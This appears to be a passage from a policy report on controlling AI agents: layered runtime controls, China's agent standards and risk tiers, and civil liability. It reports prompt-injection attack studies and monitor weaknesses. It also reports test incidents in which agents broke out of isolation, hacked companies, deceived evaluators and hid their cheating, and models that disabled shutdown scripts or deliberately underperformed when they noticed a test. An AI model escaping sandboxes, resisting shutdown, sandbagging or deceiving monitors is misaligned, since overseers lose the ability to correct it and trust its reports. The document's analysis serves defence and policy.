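Runtime controls act while an agent is still working, for example by blocking a tool call, raising an alarm or cutting the agent's network connection. An action log, by contrast, can show that an AI travel agent paid a stranger only after the money has gone.

Companies usually combine these controls with training meant to make the model behave well. If the model doesn't behave as trained, or follows an attacker's hidden text, the only protection left is the controls that don't depend on its behavior. The table applies each layer to the fake 1,900-yuan hotel deposit from the earlier example.

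| Layer | How it could limit or prevent the loss | Does it depend on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model ignores the hidden instruction | Yes |
| Limited surroundings | The agent's wallet holds only 2,000 yuan | No |
| Check on each tool call | A program refuses to pay an account number taken from a web page | No, if the program applies fixed rules |
| Monitoring of sequences | A monitor notices that the agent read a page and then paid an account named there | Partly, if the monitor relies on the agent's explanations |
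| Stopping and undoing | The payment company freezes the agent's access and tries to recall the money | No, if the agent cannot reach the switch |

### Training the model

Developers train a model by rewarding good responses, such as ignoring instructions hidden in a web page or asking before deleting a file. This makes bad actions rarer but cannot rule them out. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists further weaknesses: outsiders have trouble auditing the safeguards of closed models, users of open models can weaken or remove their safeguards, and the developer of an open model cannot repair every downloaded copy. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in its latest tests of leading models, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

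*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) measured how well agents resist prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 agents across 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts led an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment.

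Only about 3% of the attacks in the competition succeeded, but most agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact figures are out of date, but an attacker can still try as often as a service allows.

### Limiting the surroundings

The second layer restricts what the agent can reach. A company can run it in a sandbox, give it copies of files instead of the originals, and let it connect only to approved addresses. The operating system and the network enforce these limits, so even if an attacker takes complete control of the model, it still can't send data to an unapproved address.

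But a travel agent needs internet access to do its job, and every opening the company makes for legitimate work is also a possible route for an attack. The limits also depend on people configuring them correctly and on software that may have flaws.

### Checking each tool call

A control program that compares each call with what the user authorized works well when the call shows what will happen, as "Pay 640 yuan to this hotel" does. A call such as "Run this program" is harder to check because the program may delete 10,000 files or contact an unknown server once it starts. The control program would have to inspect the other program first, which is difficult, or rely on the sandbox to limit what it can do.

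Some designs also track where information came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone and a second, with no access to tools, reads untrusted text. A separate program carries out the plan and records the source of each piece of data, so it can refuse to pay an account number that appeared only on a web page. The system completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That seems a small loss for a payment agent, though the guarantee applies only to situations the security rules cover.

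Fixed rules cannot judge everything, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret, so many companies use another language model as a filter. An attacker can try to fool that model too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks succeed, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate in a developer's own test may therefore show only that the attacks used were weak.

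### Monitoring sequences of actions

An office agent may open a customer list, compress it and upload the file to a sharing service. Each step is ordinary, but together they may amount to data theft. A monitor that checks the whole sequence is more likely to detect this than one that checks each step separately.

AgentDoG, the Shanghai AI Lab tool mentioned in the previous section, is a monitor of this kind. Its developers released it in three small sizes, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so a company could run it alongside an agent without sending its records to an outside provider. They also built a test set of 500 human-checked agent interactions involving about 1,575 tools. aisafetychina reports that AgentDoG beat general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at diagnosis. Both of those models are now old, and a correct diagnosis of a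 recorded failure does not show that the monitor would have stopped it in time.

To prevent harm, a monitor has to hold an action until its check is complete. If each check takes two seconds and a job involves 200 tool calls, the user waits almost seven extra minutes. Companies can save time by holding only risky calls, such as payments and uploads, and reviewing the rest afterwards.

Stronger agents may also be harder to monitor. Researchers at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, which generates simulated workplaces for testing agents. According to aisafetychina, weaker agents in these tests caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate. A monitor should therefore read the tool calls and results and treat the agent's explanations with suspicion. Anthropic's monitors missed one of the break-ins described in the previous section because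 they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Why one error in 1,000 is too many

Suppose that one of an agent's actions in every 1,000 is harmful and the controls wrongly allow it. If p is the chance of such an error per action, n is the number of actions and the errors are independent, then:

Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1,000 actions, this gives 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An agent that makes 200 tool calls a day makes 1,000 in five working days.

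| Harmful actions allowed | After 100 actions | After 1,000 actions | After 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

In practice, errors are often not independent. If a monitor fails to recognise one type of attack, it may miss every attack of that type. At the same average error rate, the chance of at least one error is lower than in the table, but the errors are clustered. An attacker who finds the weakness can use it against thousands of agents on the same day.

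Layered checks add less protection when they fail for the same reasons. Two checks that each miss one harmful action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If both use the same language model, text that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the combined miss rate may stay close to one in 100. A spending limit enforced by a bank adds more protection than a second copy of the same monitor because it fails for different reasons.

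Rates this low are also hard to measure. A monitor that catches all 500 harmful cases in a test could still miss up to about six in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. AgentDoG's test set is useful for comparing monitors but much too small to establish a rate that low.

Making a monitor stricter reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a company with 500 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day will get about 5,000 false alarms daily. Its staff will soon stop reading the alarms carefully, just as users stop reading approval requests carefully.

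### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A model may not follow a stop command that reaches it as a message. A reliable stop blocks actions in the harness, whatever the model produces afterwards. Even then, programs and sub-agents that the agent started may keep running, and tasks it scheduled may start later. Someone has to stop these too and revoke the agent's credentials.

Stopping an agent mid-task can also do damage. If it has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, stopping it leaves the transfer half finished. Banks and databases avoid this by treating the two steps as one transaction, which either completes or has no effect, but many office tools have no such protection.

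An agent's actions are easiest to undo if the company has prepared for this. A program can save a copy of a folder before the agent changes it, or hold outgoing emails for a few minutes. It can sometimes repair the damage with a second action, such as cancelling a refundable hotel booking, but it can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the document.

Researchers at Tianjin University developed AIR, a system that detects incidents while an agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes new rules to block similar failures. In tests with coding agents, robots and agents that operate a computer, its success rates for detecting incidents, repairing the damage and removing the cause each exceeded 90%, according to aisafetychina. AIR relies on the agent to do the repairs with its existing tools, which makes sense after a mistake but would be unwise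 if an attacker controlled the agent.

### What the Chinese documents ask for

The Implementation Opinions cover every layer except training, but only in general terms. Item 7 calls for "embedded rules and behavioral guardrails" (Geopolitechs translation) to keep agents lawful in public, private and specialised environments. The ministries do not define "guardrail", which could mean an instruction in the model's prompt, a second model that filters tool calls or a fixed rule in a control program. These offer very different protection. Item 10 calls for regular early warning and for people and machines to jointly review, intercept and block actions. Item 8 calls for research into detecting attacks and preventing a loss of operational control.

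TC260 aimed its guidelines on deploying and using agents at the organisations that deploy them. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* gives the issue date as 1 July 2026, after a consultation from 31 March to 15 April. The consultation opened in the same month as most of the OpenClaw alerts. Deployers are a sensible audience because, however well an AI company trains its model, they decide which folders the agent may open and whether it runs on a server with customer data.

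The broader AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is not mandatory, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports.

The framework sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

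- identity and permissions, such as stolen credentials or excessive access;
- reasoning and planning, such as misread intentions or a hijacked goal;
- calls to tools, including tools that an attacker has tampered with;
- memory, which may be false, poisoned or stolen.

No single layer covers all four risks. More restrictive credentials reduce the first risk but don't address a poisoned memory, which a monitor may detect only weeks later, when the agent acts on it.

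Appendix 2 is a nine-page risk management framework for agents. The main text has separate guidance for developing models and for building, deploying, running and using applications. Under the framework, companies should build safety into every step from design and development to launch, operation and retirement, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

At the design stage, the company would decide which tools the travel agent gets and where to put its stop switch. Before launch, it would test the guardrails with fake hotel pages, and during operation it would monitor payments and practise shutting the agent down. Retirement is easy to neglect, but an agent that nobody uses any more may still hold a valid token for the company's bank account.

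China asks companies for guardrails but does not yet have a routine way to test whether they work. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television that regular professional testing of guardrails was among the gaps that urgently needed filling, 央广网 reports.

### The break-ins during tests

In 2026, models from four American companies entered real organisations' systems during tests. These cases show which layers of control failed, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do the same. In most such tests, testers tell the model to attack something, an instruction that a hotel-booking agent would not receive.

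The best-documented cases are Anthropic's, described in the previous section. A configuration error had removed the network limit, so the only safeguard left was for the model to recognise that its targets were real and stop. In several cases it did not. Anthropic found recklessness but no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it disclosed between July and September.

OpenAI's case is more troubling because the agent got around restrictions that were already in place. During a cybersecurity exercise in July, it broke out of its isolation and entered another company's systems, according to Sina News's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). It also deceived the evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reviewed the case in a brief on 21 September.

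Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

All four companies have far more security staff than a typical business that uses agents, yet they can still misconfigure a test environment or overlook a way out of it. A small travel company can hardly count on avoiding the same mistakes.

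### Whether hard limits keep agents controllable

*China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how China has chosen to tighten controls on agents instead of slowing AI development. That choice is easier to defend if the controls can contain a misbehaving agent.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and shutdown are enough to control AI agents. They consider some American scenarios unrealistic, such as an agent that evades its resource limits, trades online or finds grey-market ways to obtain more resources. A Chinese state-affiliated think tank reached a similar judgement in 2025, according to AI Safety in China. It accepted that advanced AI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term.

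The argument is strong because these limits work without the model's cooperation. An AI travel agent cannot spend 3,000 yuan from a wallet that holds 2,000, however clever it is. Anthropic's cases do not refute this, because an experimenter forgetting to disconnect a model from the internet does not show that disconnecting it would have failed.

Each limit nevertheless covers less than it seems to. A spending ceiling restricts only losses that pass through the agent's own account. Claude Mythos 5, for example, paid nothing to upload the malicious package that 15 systems installed. A computing quota restricts only the machines assigned to the agent, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems may be able to use those too. Agents can also sometimes get past access restrictions, as OpenAI's case shows.

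A shutdown works only if someone knows it is needed. Anthropic took months to find some of the break-ins, and by then the models had long since finished.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 also cites industry reports of individual models that were ordered to stop but continued by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests.

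*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested whether models would interfere with being shut down. Models were given a series of simple problems and told of a shutdown before they had finished. Several leading models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, some even after an explicit instruction not to, and in the worst condition this happened in up to 97% of runs. The mechanism was a file that the models could edit, whereas a cloud provider can switch off the machine from outside. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against shutdown mechanisms that a model can edit than against shutdown in general.

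TC260's warnings matter in this debate because it is China's most influential AI standards body, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its concern also predates the summer's incidents. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the aim of the 2025 version had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The optimism that Geopolitechs describes is therefore common among Chinese experts but not universal.

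Optimism about controlling a running agent is justified when the agent cannot change its own limits, the limits cover everything it can affect, and someone is monitoring them. A bank's payment agent may come close to meeting these conditions, but an OpenClaw agent that runs with its owner's full privileges and keeps working overnight does not.

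## How risk tiers, testing and standards turn guidance into obligations

A hospital's treatment agent should need stronger proof that its controls work than an agent that books meeting rooms. Item 11 of the Implementation Opinions divides agents into two groups for this purpose, by where people use them and how much harm they could do.

Agents in sensitive sectors and key industries are to be subject to filing, testing, recalls and official approval of their uses. In lower-risk fields, such as everyday entertainment and office work, the ministries rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules.

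### What each group would have to do

In a sensitive sector, officials must approve a use before any product is tested for it. Health officials, for example, might let agents draft treatment plans but not prescribe drugs. A company could not then submit a filing for an agent that prescribes, however well the agent performs.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write TC260's Framework 3.0, told state television that companies would assess themselves, outside testers would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks, 央广网 reports. Item 12 of the Opinions calls for third-party testing and mutual recognition of results, so that a company need not repeat the same test for every customer. Testers that rely on fees from the companies they test have a reason to be lenient, so the reliability of their results depends heavily on how often regulators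 check.

The idea of a recall does not fit software well, and the ministries do not explain which steps would count as one. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off or restore an earlier version within minutes. The developer of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

The duties for everyday agents are just as vague. "Information reporting" could mean sending the regulator a product description once, or reporting every serious accident.

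### How officials might grade an agent

Two groups are too few to distinguish an agent that books hotels from one that pays invoices. In Framework 3.0, TC260 grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, following principles set out in Appendix 1. The previous version used the same criteria and named five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

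On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard that would turn such principles into a method for all AI applications, including agents. According to China Briefing (2026), a company first classifies its application by scenario, by task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and by capability. It then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe the effects would be, and assigns one of five levels. The strictest result determines the overall level.

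Suppose an office assistant is rated "low" for physical harm, "general" for false information, and "relatively serious" for computer security because it can run programs. Its overall level is "relatively serious", the highest of the three. Averaging the ratings would obscure the risk from its ability to run programs.

Unlike the framework, the draft does not include scale among its three classification criteria, although a company could consider it when judging severity. The difference matters for agents because overspending by 20 yuan is a nuisance to one user, but the same fault in a product with 50 million users could cost them a billion yuan in total.

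Developers and operators would grade their own applications, so a company that expects a higher level to bring more duties has a reason to choose a lower one. The draft also expects developers and operators to reassess their applications over time. For agents, a new permission would be a sensible trigger for reassessment, because an assistant that gains access to a payment service is riskier even if its model has not changed.

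### An office assistant and a loan approval agent

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that sorts email, drafts replies and books meeting rooms, and a bank uses an agent that approves or rejects consumer loan applications.

| | Office assistant | Loan approval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Office work, which item 11 names as lower-risk | Finance, which is likely to count as sensitive |
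| Task | Drafting text and taking small actions | Deciding whether a person gets credit |
| Likely duties under item 11 | Self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules | Approved use, filing, testing, possible recall |
| Missing threshold | Which permissions would move it out of the lower-risk group | What loan size or number of customers triggers each duty |

The right-hand column is a forecast, because financial regulators would first have to implement item 11. If they do, Geopolitechs expects companies selling to banks or hospitals to need test records and outside evaluations as well as a capable model.

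The bank already has duties under earlier law that apply whether it uses an agent or an older scoring program. The Personal Information Protection Law requires it to assess the effects on applicants before it uses automated decisions, and to keep the assessment for at least three years. China's rules on banks' online lending also require it to have a human review procedure to supplement automatic approval, and to define what triggers a review.

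Classification gets harder when the products overlap. If a loan officer asks the office assistant to summarise applications and accepts almost every recommendation, the assistant is in effect helping to decide who gets credit, perhaps without its maker's knowledge. Classification under item 11 depends on the scenario, which suggests stricter treatment. But the item does not specify whether the bank or the software company would have to file, or whether an agent that only recommends a decision belongs in the same group as one that makes it.

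Some agents may also face an ethics review. Measures that MIIT and nine other institutions finalised in April 2026 require companies to set up committees to review AI projects. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) notes that highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may also need review by outside experts. That could cover an agent that dispatches electricity, but probably not the loan agent, because wrongly refusing a loan does not physically endanger anyone. Chinese policies can therefore differ on whether the same product is sensitive.

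### The types of Chinese standard

Item 11 refers to "security standards" without specifying which ones. Chinese standards differ greatly in how binding they are, and the abbreviation before a standard's number usually shows its type.

| Type | Who issues it | Force | Example for agents or AI applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association standard (T/) | An industry association | Voluntary | Shanghai draft on grading agents' capabilities |
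| Practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Advice | Draft on security when agents interact |
| Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | The national standards administration | Guidance | The GB/Z 185 series on connecting agents |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration | Voluntary unless something else requires it | Draft on grading AI applications |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council or a body it authorises | Binding | Planned standard on the security of agent applications |

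Associations can publish quickly, and their documents can conflict, as the two on dual authorization did. Shanghai's AI industry association circulated its draft on grading agents' capabilities in February 2026, three months before the Opinions. A high capability grade would mean that an agent can do a lot, which is nearly the opposite of a low risk grade, so buyers should not treat the two scales as interchangeable.

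SESEC reports that in new fields the standards administration first issues guiding documents, a weaker type of standard, to build agreement quickly and set limits early. The administration also plans standards on auditing agents and on transactions between them, but has not said whether these will be mandatory.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A regulator can use a voluntary text to interpret a vague law. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires companies to protect their networks but does not list every precaution. If a recommended standard calls for agents to have separate credentials, and a company lets 50 agents share one password, an inspector can cite the standard as evidence that the company's protection was inadequate. Any fine would still be based on the law. Regulators could use Framework 3.0 in the same way. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*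 (2026) that companies that follow it voluntarily may gain their users' trust.

Buyers can make a standard binding by contract. China Briefing expects state-owned companies and regulated sectors to ask in tenders for conformity with the grading standard before any law requires it. A supplier that refused would lose the sale. Platforms have similar power over small developers, since an app store can demand a test certificate before it lists an agent. This is one way the "platform governance" in item 11 could become a condition of entry.

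A company can also bind itself to a recommended standard. China's Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards their products and services follow, and they must then meet those standards. A start-up that advertises conformity with a recommended standard to attract customers therefore can't later treat it as optional.

Finally, the government can make a voluntary text mandatory, as it plans to do with the agent identity code. It has already done this with guidance on labelling AI-generated content. TC260 published a practice guide on labelling in August 2023. Two years later, CAC rules requiring labels took effect on the same day as a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which specifies how to apply them.

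Framework 3.0 may be an early stage of the same process. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, suggested that TC260's framework could preview standards and possibly regulations. The five levels in the 2025 framework reappeared ten months later in the proposed national standard on grading, which supports their view. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing into new binding rules.

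### How testing for generative AI became a condition of release

China's regulation of chatbots is the best guide to what might happen with agents. The Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and filing, but China issued them without any test that an engineer could run.

In February 2024, TC260 published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that ranked below a national standard and was not binding by itself. It called for providers to assess their services against its requirements and submit the results when they filed. Companies that wanted to launch a chatbot therefore treated meeting those requirements as a condition of launch.

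The document lists 31 risks, ranging from content that endangers the state to discrimination and leaks of personal data. Several of its tests have numerical pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check pieces of training data | 4,000 pieces | At least 96% acceptable |
| People check the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model receives questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
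| The model receives questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything. A question about China's political system might belong in either of the last two groups, depending on its wording. Companies have to build and update the question banks themselves.

In April 2025 the standards administration published a national version, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The standard is only recommended, so a provider could try to demonstrate safety in another way, but a provider waiting to launch a product has little reason to do so.

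More than 700 generative AI models had completed registration by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing. Agencies reportedly charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to help with a filing. Legal 500 reports that a national CAC campaign in April 2026 targeted failure to file, among other things, and that in June the CAC opened a platform for public complaints about AI.

Regulators could attach agent tests to filing in the same way, without waiting for a general AI law, but they could not just reuse the chatbot pass marks. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 deliberately difficult questions. If an agent made 200 tool calls a day and failed at the same 10% rate, it would take 20 unacceptable actions daily.

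Testers would also need to judge whole tasks rather than single tool calls. They would run the agent in a simulated office with some hostile emails and web pages, then check what happened to the files and the money. The pass mark should depend on the damage an error would cause, so a tester might accept a few badly sorted emails in 1,000 but no unauthorized payments.

### The standards planned for agents

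TC260 has started to fill the gap with a 90-page report on 11 threats to agents, with countermeasures for each. According to aisafetychina, the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control of agents.

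Six of the report's eight proposed standards have priority for the next one to two years. They cover subjects such as testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents, and the classification of agent applications. A general security framework comes first on the list. That order makes sense because laboratories can hardly compare test results until they agree on what counts as an unauthorized action.

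The more consequential project is a planned mandatory standard on agent safety, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards administration, ordered it on 27 June 2026 as plan 20263116-Q-252. The CAC is in charge and TC260 does the technical work. The named drafters are China Mobile, the standards institute CESI, and CNCERT, the emergency response team that issued some of the OpenClaw warnings.

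The notice covers 29 mandatory standards, most of them for physical products such as woodworking machines, farm equipment and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard has the longest schedule, at 18 months. It is also the only one for which the administration ordered an English version, so its readers will evidently include foreign companies.

China's drafting project for the standard has a target date of late December 2027, eighteen months after the notice and a few weeks after the EU's duties for sensitive uses of AI are due to begin. The Chinese duties may well start later, because the date is a target and companies usually get a transition period after a mandatory standard is published.

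The notice gives the standard's title and timetable but no requirements. The risks that prompted the project, such as uncontrolled permissions and departures from the user's intention, suggest that the standard will cover authorization. How strictly it constrains products will depend on its wording. Almost any product could meet a requirement such as "Agents shall have appropriate permission controls", but a laboratory could test one such as "The system shall refuse a payment that exceeds the user's limit, whatever the model outputs".

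A mandatory standard could impose legal obligations, which the ministries could not do in the Opinions. The Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, and leaves the penalties to other statutes, such as those on product quality and consumer rights. If the standard required agents to stay within their users' authorization, a provider whose product had no control to enforce that limit would be breaking the law, even if no personal data leaked. A single mistaken deletion by an agent would not necessarily breach the standard, because the standard would apply to how the company built and ran the agent.

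However, the standard is planned to cover agents offered to the public, which leaves a large gap. It would include the office assistant if its maker sells it openly, but it might not include a loan agent that a bank built for its own staff, even though the loan agent can do more harm. Financial regulators would have to write their own rules for it. Some of that work is under way, as TC260 began looking in July for participants to draft security documents for AI in finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

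### Standards in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act gives companies a legal incentive to follow voluntary standards. European standards organisations write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system meeting the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. A system that meets a standard covering only logging, for example, is not presumed to comply with the requirements on human oversight.

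A provider may prove compliance without following the standard, but then it has to supply all the evidence and arguments itself. An authority can also challenge the presumption of compliance, for instance if tests show that the product does not work as documented.

Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the loan agent's provider will have binding duties. The provider will normally check for itself that the agent complies, without first sending it to an official or an outside laboratory. In China, the duties in item 11 still need other rules to make them binding. But the model they follow would put the provider in contact with a regulator around the time of release, so Chinese officials would probably see more of the product early on than European officials would.

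The European method is vulnerable to late standards. Companies need the standards to know in detail what the law requires, and when the standards were late, legislators postponed the law. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards are not ready, but that would take much of the same expertise.

The United States has no general federal AI law, so following NIST's standards can't create a presumption of compliance with one. Contracts can still make the standards binding. For example, American defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information must follow NIST's security requirements, SP 800-171, under the terms of their contracts. A similar clause for agents would apply to thousands of companies without an act of Congress.

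States can also give NIST's work legal weight. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. This encourages companies to look for problems, whereas China's filing process mostly encourages them to pass a test before release.

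### Whether standards favour large firms

Large companies can spare engineers for committee meetings, and they have an incentive to propose rules that their products already meet. A January 2026 TC260 draft guide on the security of AI applications lists 22 organisations as drafters. The technology companies among them are Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant Group, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. The list also includes two of China's biggest banks but no start-ups.

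Of the 22 organisations on the same list, 14 are public institutes, government centres or state-backed laboratories, which weakens the idea that technology companies control the process. The state's interests are at least as well represented as those of big companies, while users and small developers have no obvious representative. TC260's working group on AI safety includes Concordia AI, a safety organisation that does not sell agents, but one such member is a modest counterweight.

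Defenders of the system can reply that a standard written without Huawei or Alibaba might be impossible to implement, and that those companies' engineers have seen failures at a scale few others have. Public consultation gives smaller companies a chance to object, but a short one makes this harder. TC260's consultation on its guide to interactions between agents lasted two weeks, and a very small company may not notice a consultation that short in time.

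Cost is probably a greater threat to small firms than deliberate exclusion. A fee of 80,000 yuan is negligible for Alibaba but could cover a junior programmer's salary for several months. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting a model company's test results for the model and asking the small developer to test only its own harness, tools and permissions. Mutual recognition under item 12 would help with this. A public test environment would help even more, because building a simulated bank costs about the same however many customers a firm has.

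### Whether standards can keep up

The craze for OpenClaw in China had faded by September 2026, ten months after it appeared. The mandatory standard was allotted 18 months, so a committee that began by regulating OpenClaw's skills and default settings might finish after most users had moved to something else.

TC260 responds by publishing less binding documents more often. It has updated its framework every year since 2024, and version 3.0 calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. These are legal arrangements, unlike the software sandboxes that isolate an agent. Regulators could use a sandbox to see how a loan agent fails on 1,000 real applications before they set a threshold that applies to 10 million.

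However, the quick documents are voluntary, so companies can ignore them during the long wait for the binding one. A better reply to the objection is that some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A rule that an agent must not be able to raise its own spending limit would have suited the agents of 2025 and will probably suit those of 2030. A list of known prompt injections may be out of date within weeks, because attackers adapt to each defence.

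The drafters could therefore put the lasting duties in the mandatory standard and leave the attack collections and test tasks to a guide that TC260 revises every few months. Testers would also have to keep some tasks secret, or companies would train their agents to pass them. Secret tasks would make the test less predictable for companies, particularly small ones that cannot afford to fail it, but a fully published test would soon reveal little about how an agent handles unfamiliar attacks.

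## Who pays for the damage when an agent exceeds its authority

A mandatory standard may one day let Chinese officials act against a company whose agent ignores its spending limit. But a fine goes to the state, so the user still has to sue to recover the lost money. A court then decides under civil law who bears the loss.

The Implementation Opinions contain no penalty clause and don't specify who must keep an agent within its user's authorization. An injured person can still sue, because a civil claim doesn't need a penalty clause, and a judge deciding whether a provider was careless could treat item 6 as a sign of what the authorities expect from a careful company. A lawsuit is therefore the main way for an injured person in China to give an authorization limit practical effect. But suing is slow and expensive, and hardly anyone will do it over a loss as small as a 640-yuan hotel room.

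### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes, which took effect the same day. Nine of its 24 articles deal with torts (civil wrongs such as damaging property or invading privacy) and five with intellectual property. The rest cover general principles, evidence, crime and the courts' own working methods. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing statutes but creates no new law. Japan's economy ministry took a similar approach in April with a guide to interpreting civil liability in the use of AI.

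Article 3 makes fault the general rule. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the injured person must show that the defendant was careless or acted deliberately. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, a law professor's commentary on the opinion, explains how this differs between types of AI:

| Type of AI | Basis of liability | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a physical product, such as a self-driving car | Product liability | A defect that caused the damage |
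| Generative AI service | Fault | Carelessness or intent that caused the damage |
| High-risk AI service in medicine or finance | Fault, with a higher duty of care | The same, judged by a stricter measure |

The court's summary of the 24 articles lists no provision on agents. A hotel-cleaning robot would fit the product category. A software agent runs on a generative model, so a court would probably apply the fault rule. But Sun justifies that rule by arguing that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone, which describes a chatbot better than an agent that can empty a bank account.

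Article 3 includes the degree of autonomy among the factors for judging fault, along with the setting, the system's transparency and risks, the precautions that were technically possible, and the user's ability to foresee and control the harm. It does not specify whether more autonomy makes a provider's duty stricter. A provider could argue that it cannot foresee everything a highly autonomous agent will do, while the user could reply that the provider sold the agent to work without supervision.

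An official comment on copyright cases favours the user's argument. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care. On that principle, a provider that designs an agent to work overnight without supervision should build in more of the limits itself, though some of the responsibility returns to a user who switched off the approval requests. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), Fang Jianzhong criticises the opinion because its standard of fault is hard to apply, and agents are a good example of the problem.

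The opinion gives providers of generative AI some protection when their model's output harms someone's reputation or privacy. The provider is liable if it receives a proper notice and fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the model from generating the content. The court official Si Yanli defended this rule by saying that providers cannot foresee every prompt or review every result, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

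That defence is weaker for agents. The harness already handles each tool call before it runs, so a provider can check a payment automatically without reading millions of answers. A notice also comes too late once a payment has gone through.

Providers cannot always wait for a notice before acting, either. According to the People's Court Daily report *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court's judicial committee said that companies must not take profits without responsibility and that judges may apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Article 1197 makes an online service share liability with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights and does nothing. It does not directly cover an agent's mistakes, but by analogy, a provider that ignored 500 complaints about the same unauthorized purchase would struggle to deny fault.

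### Evidence that the other side holds

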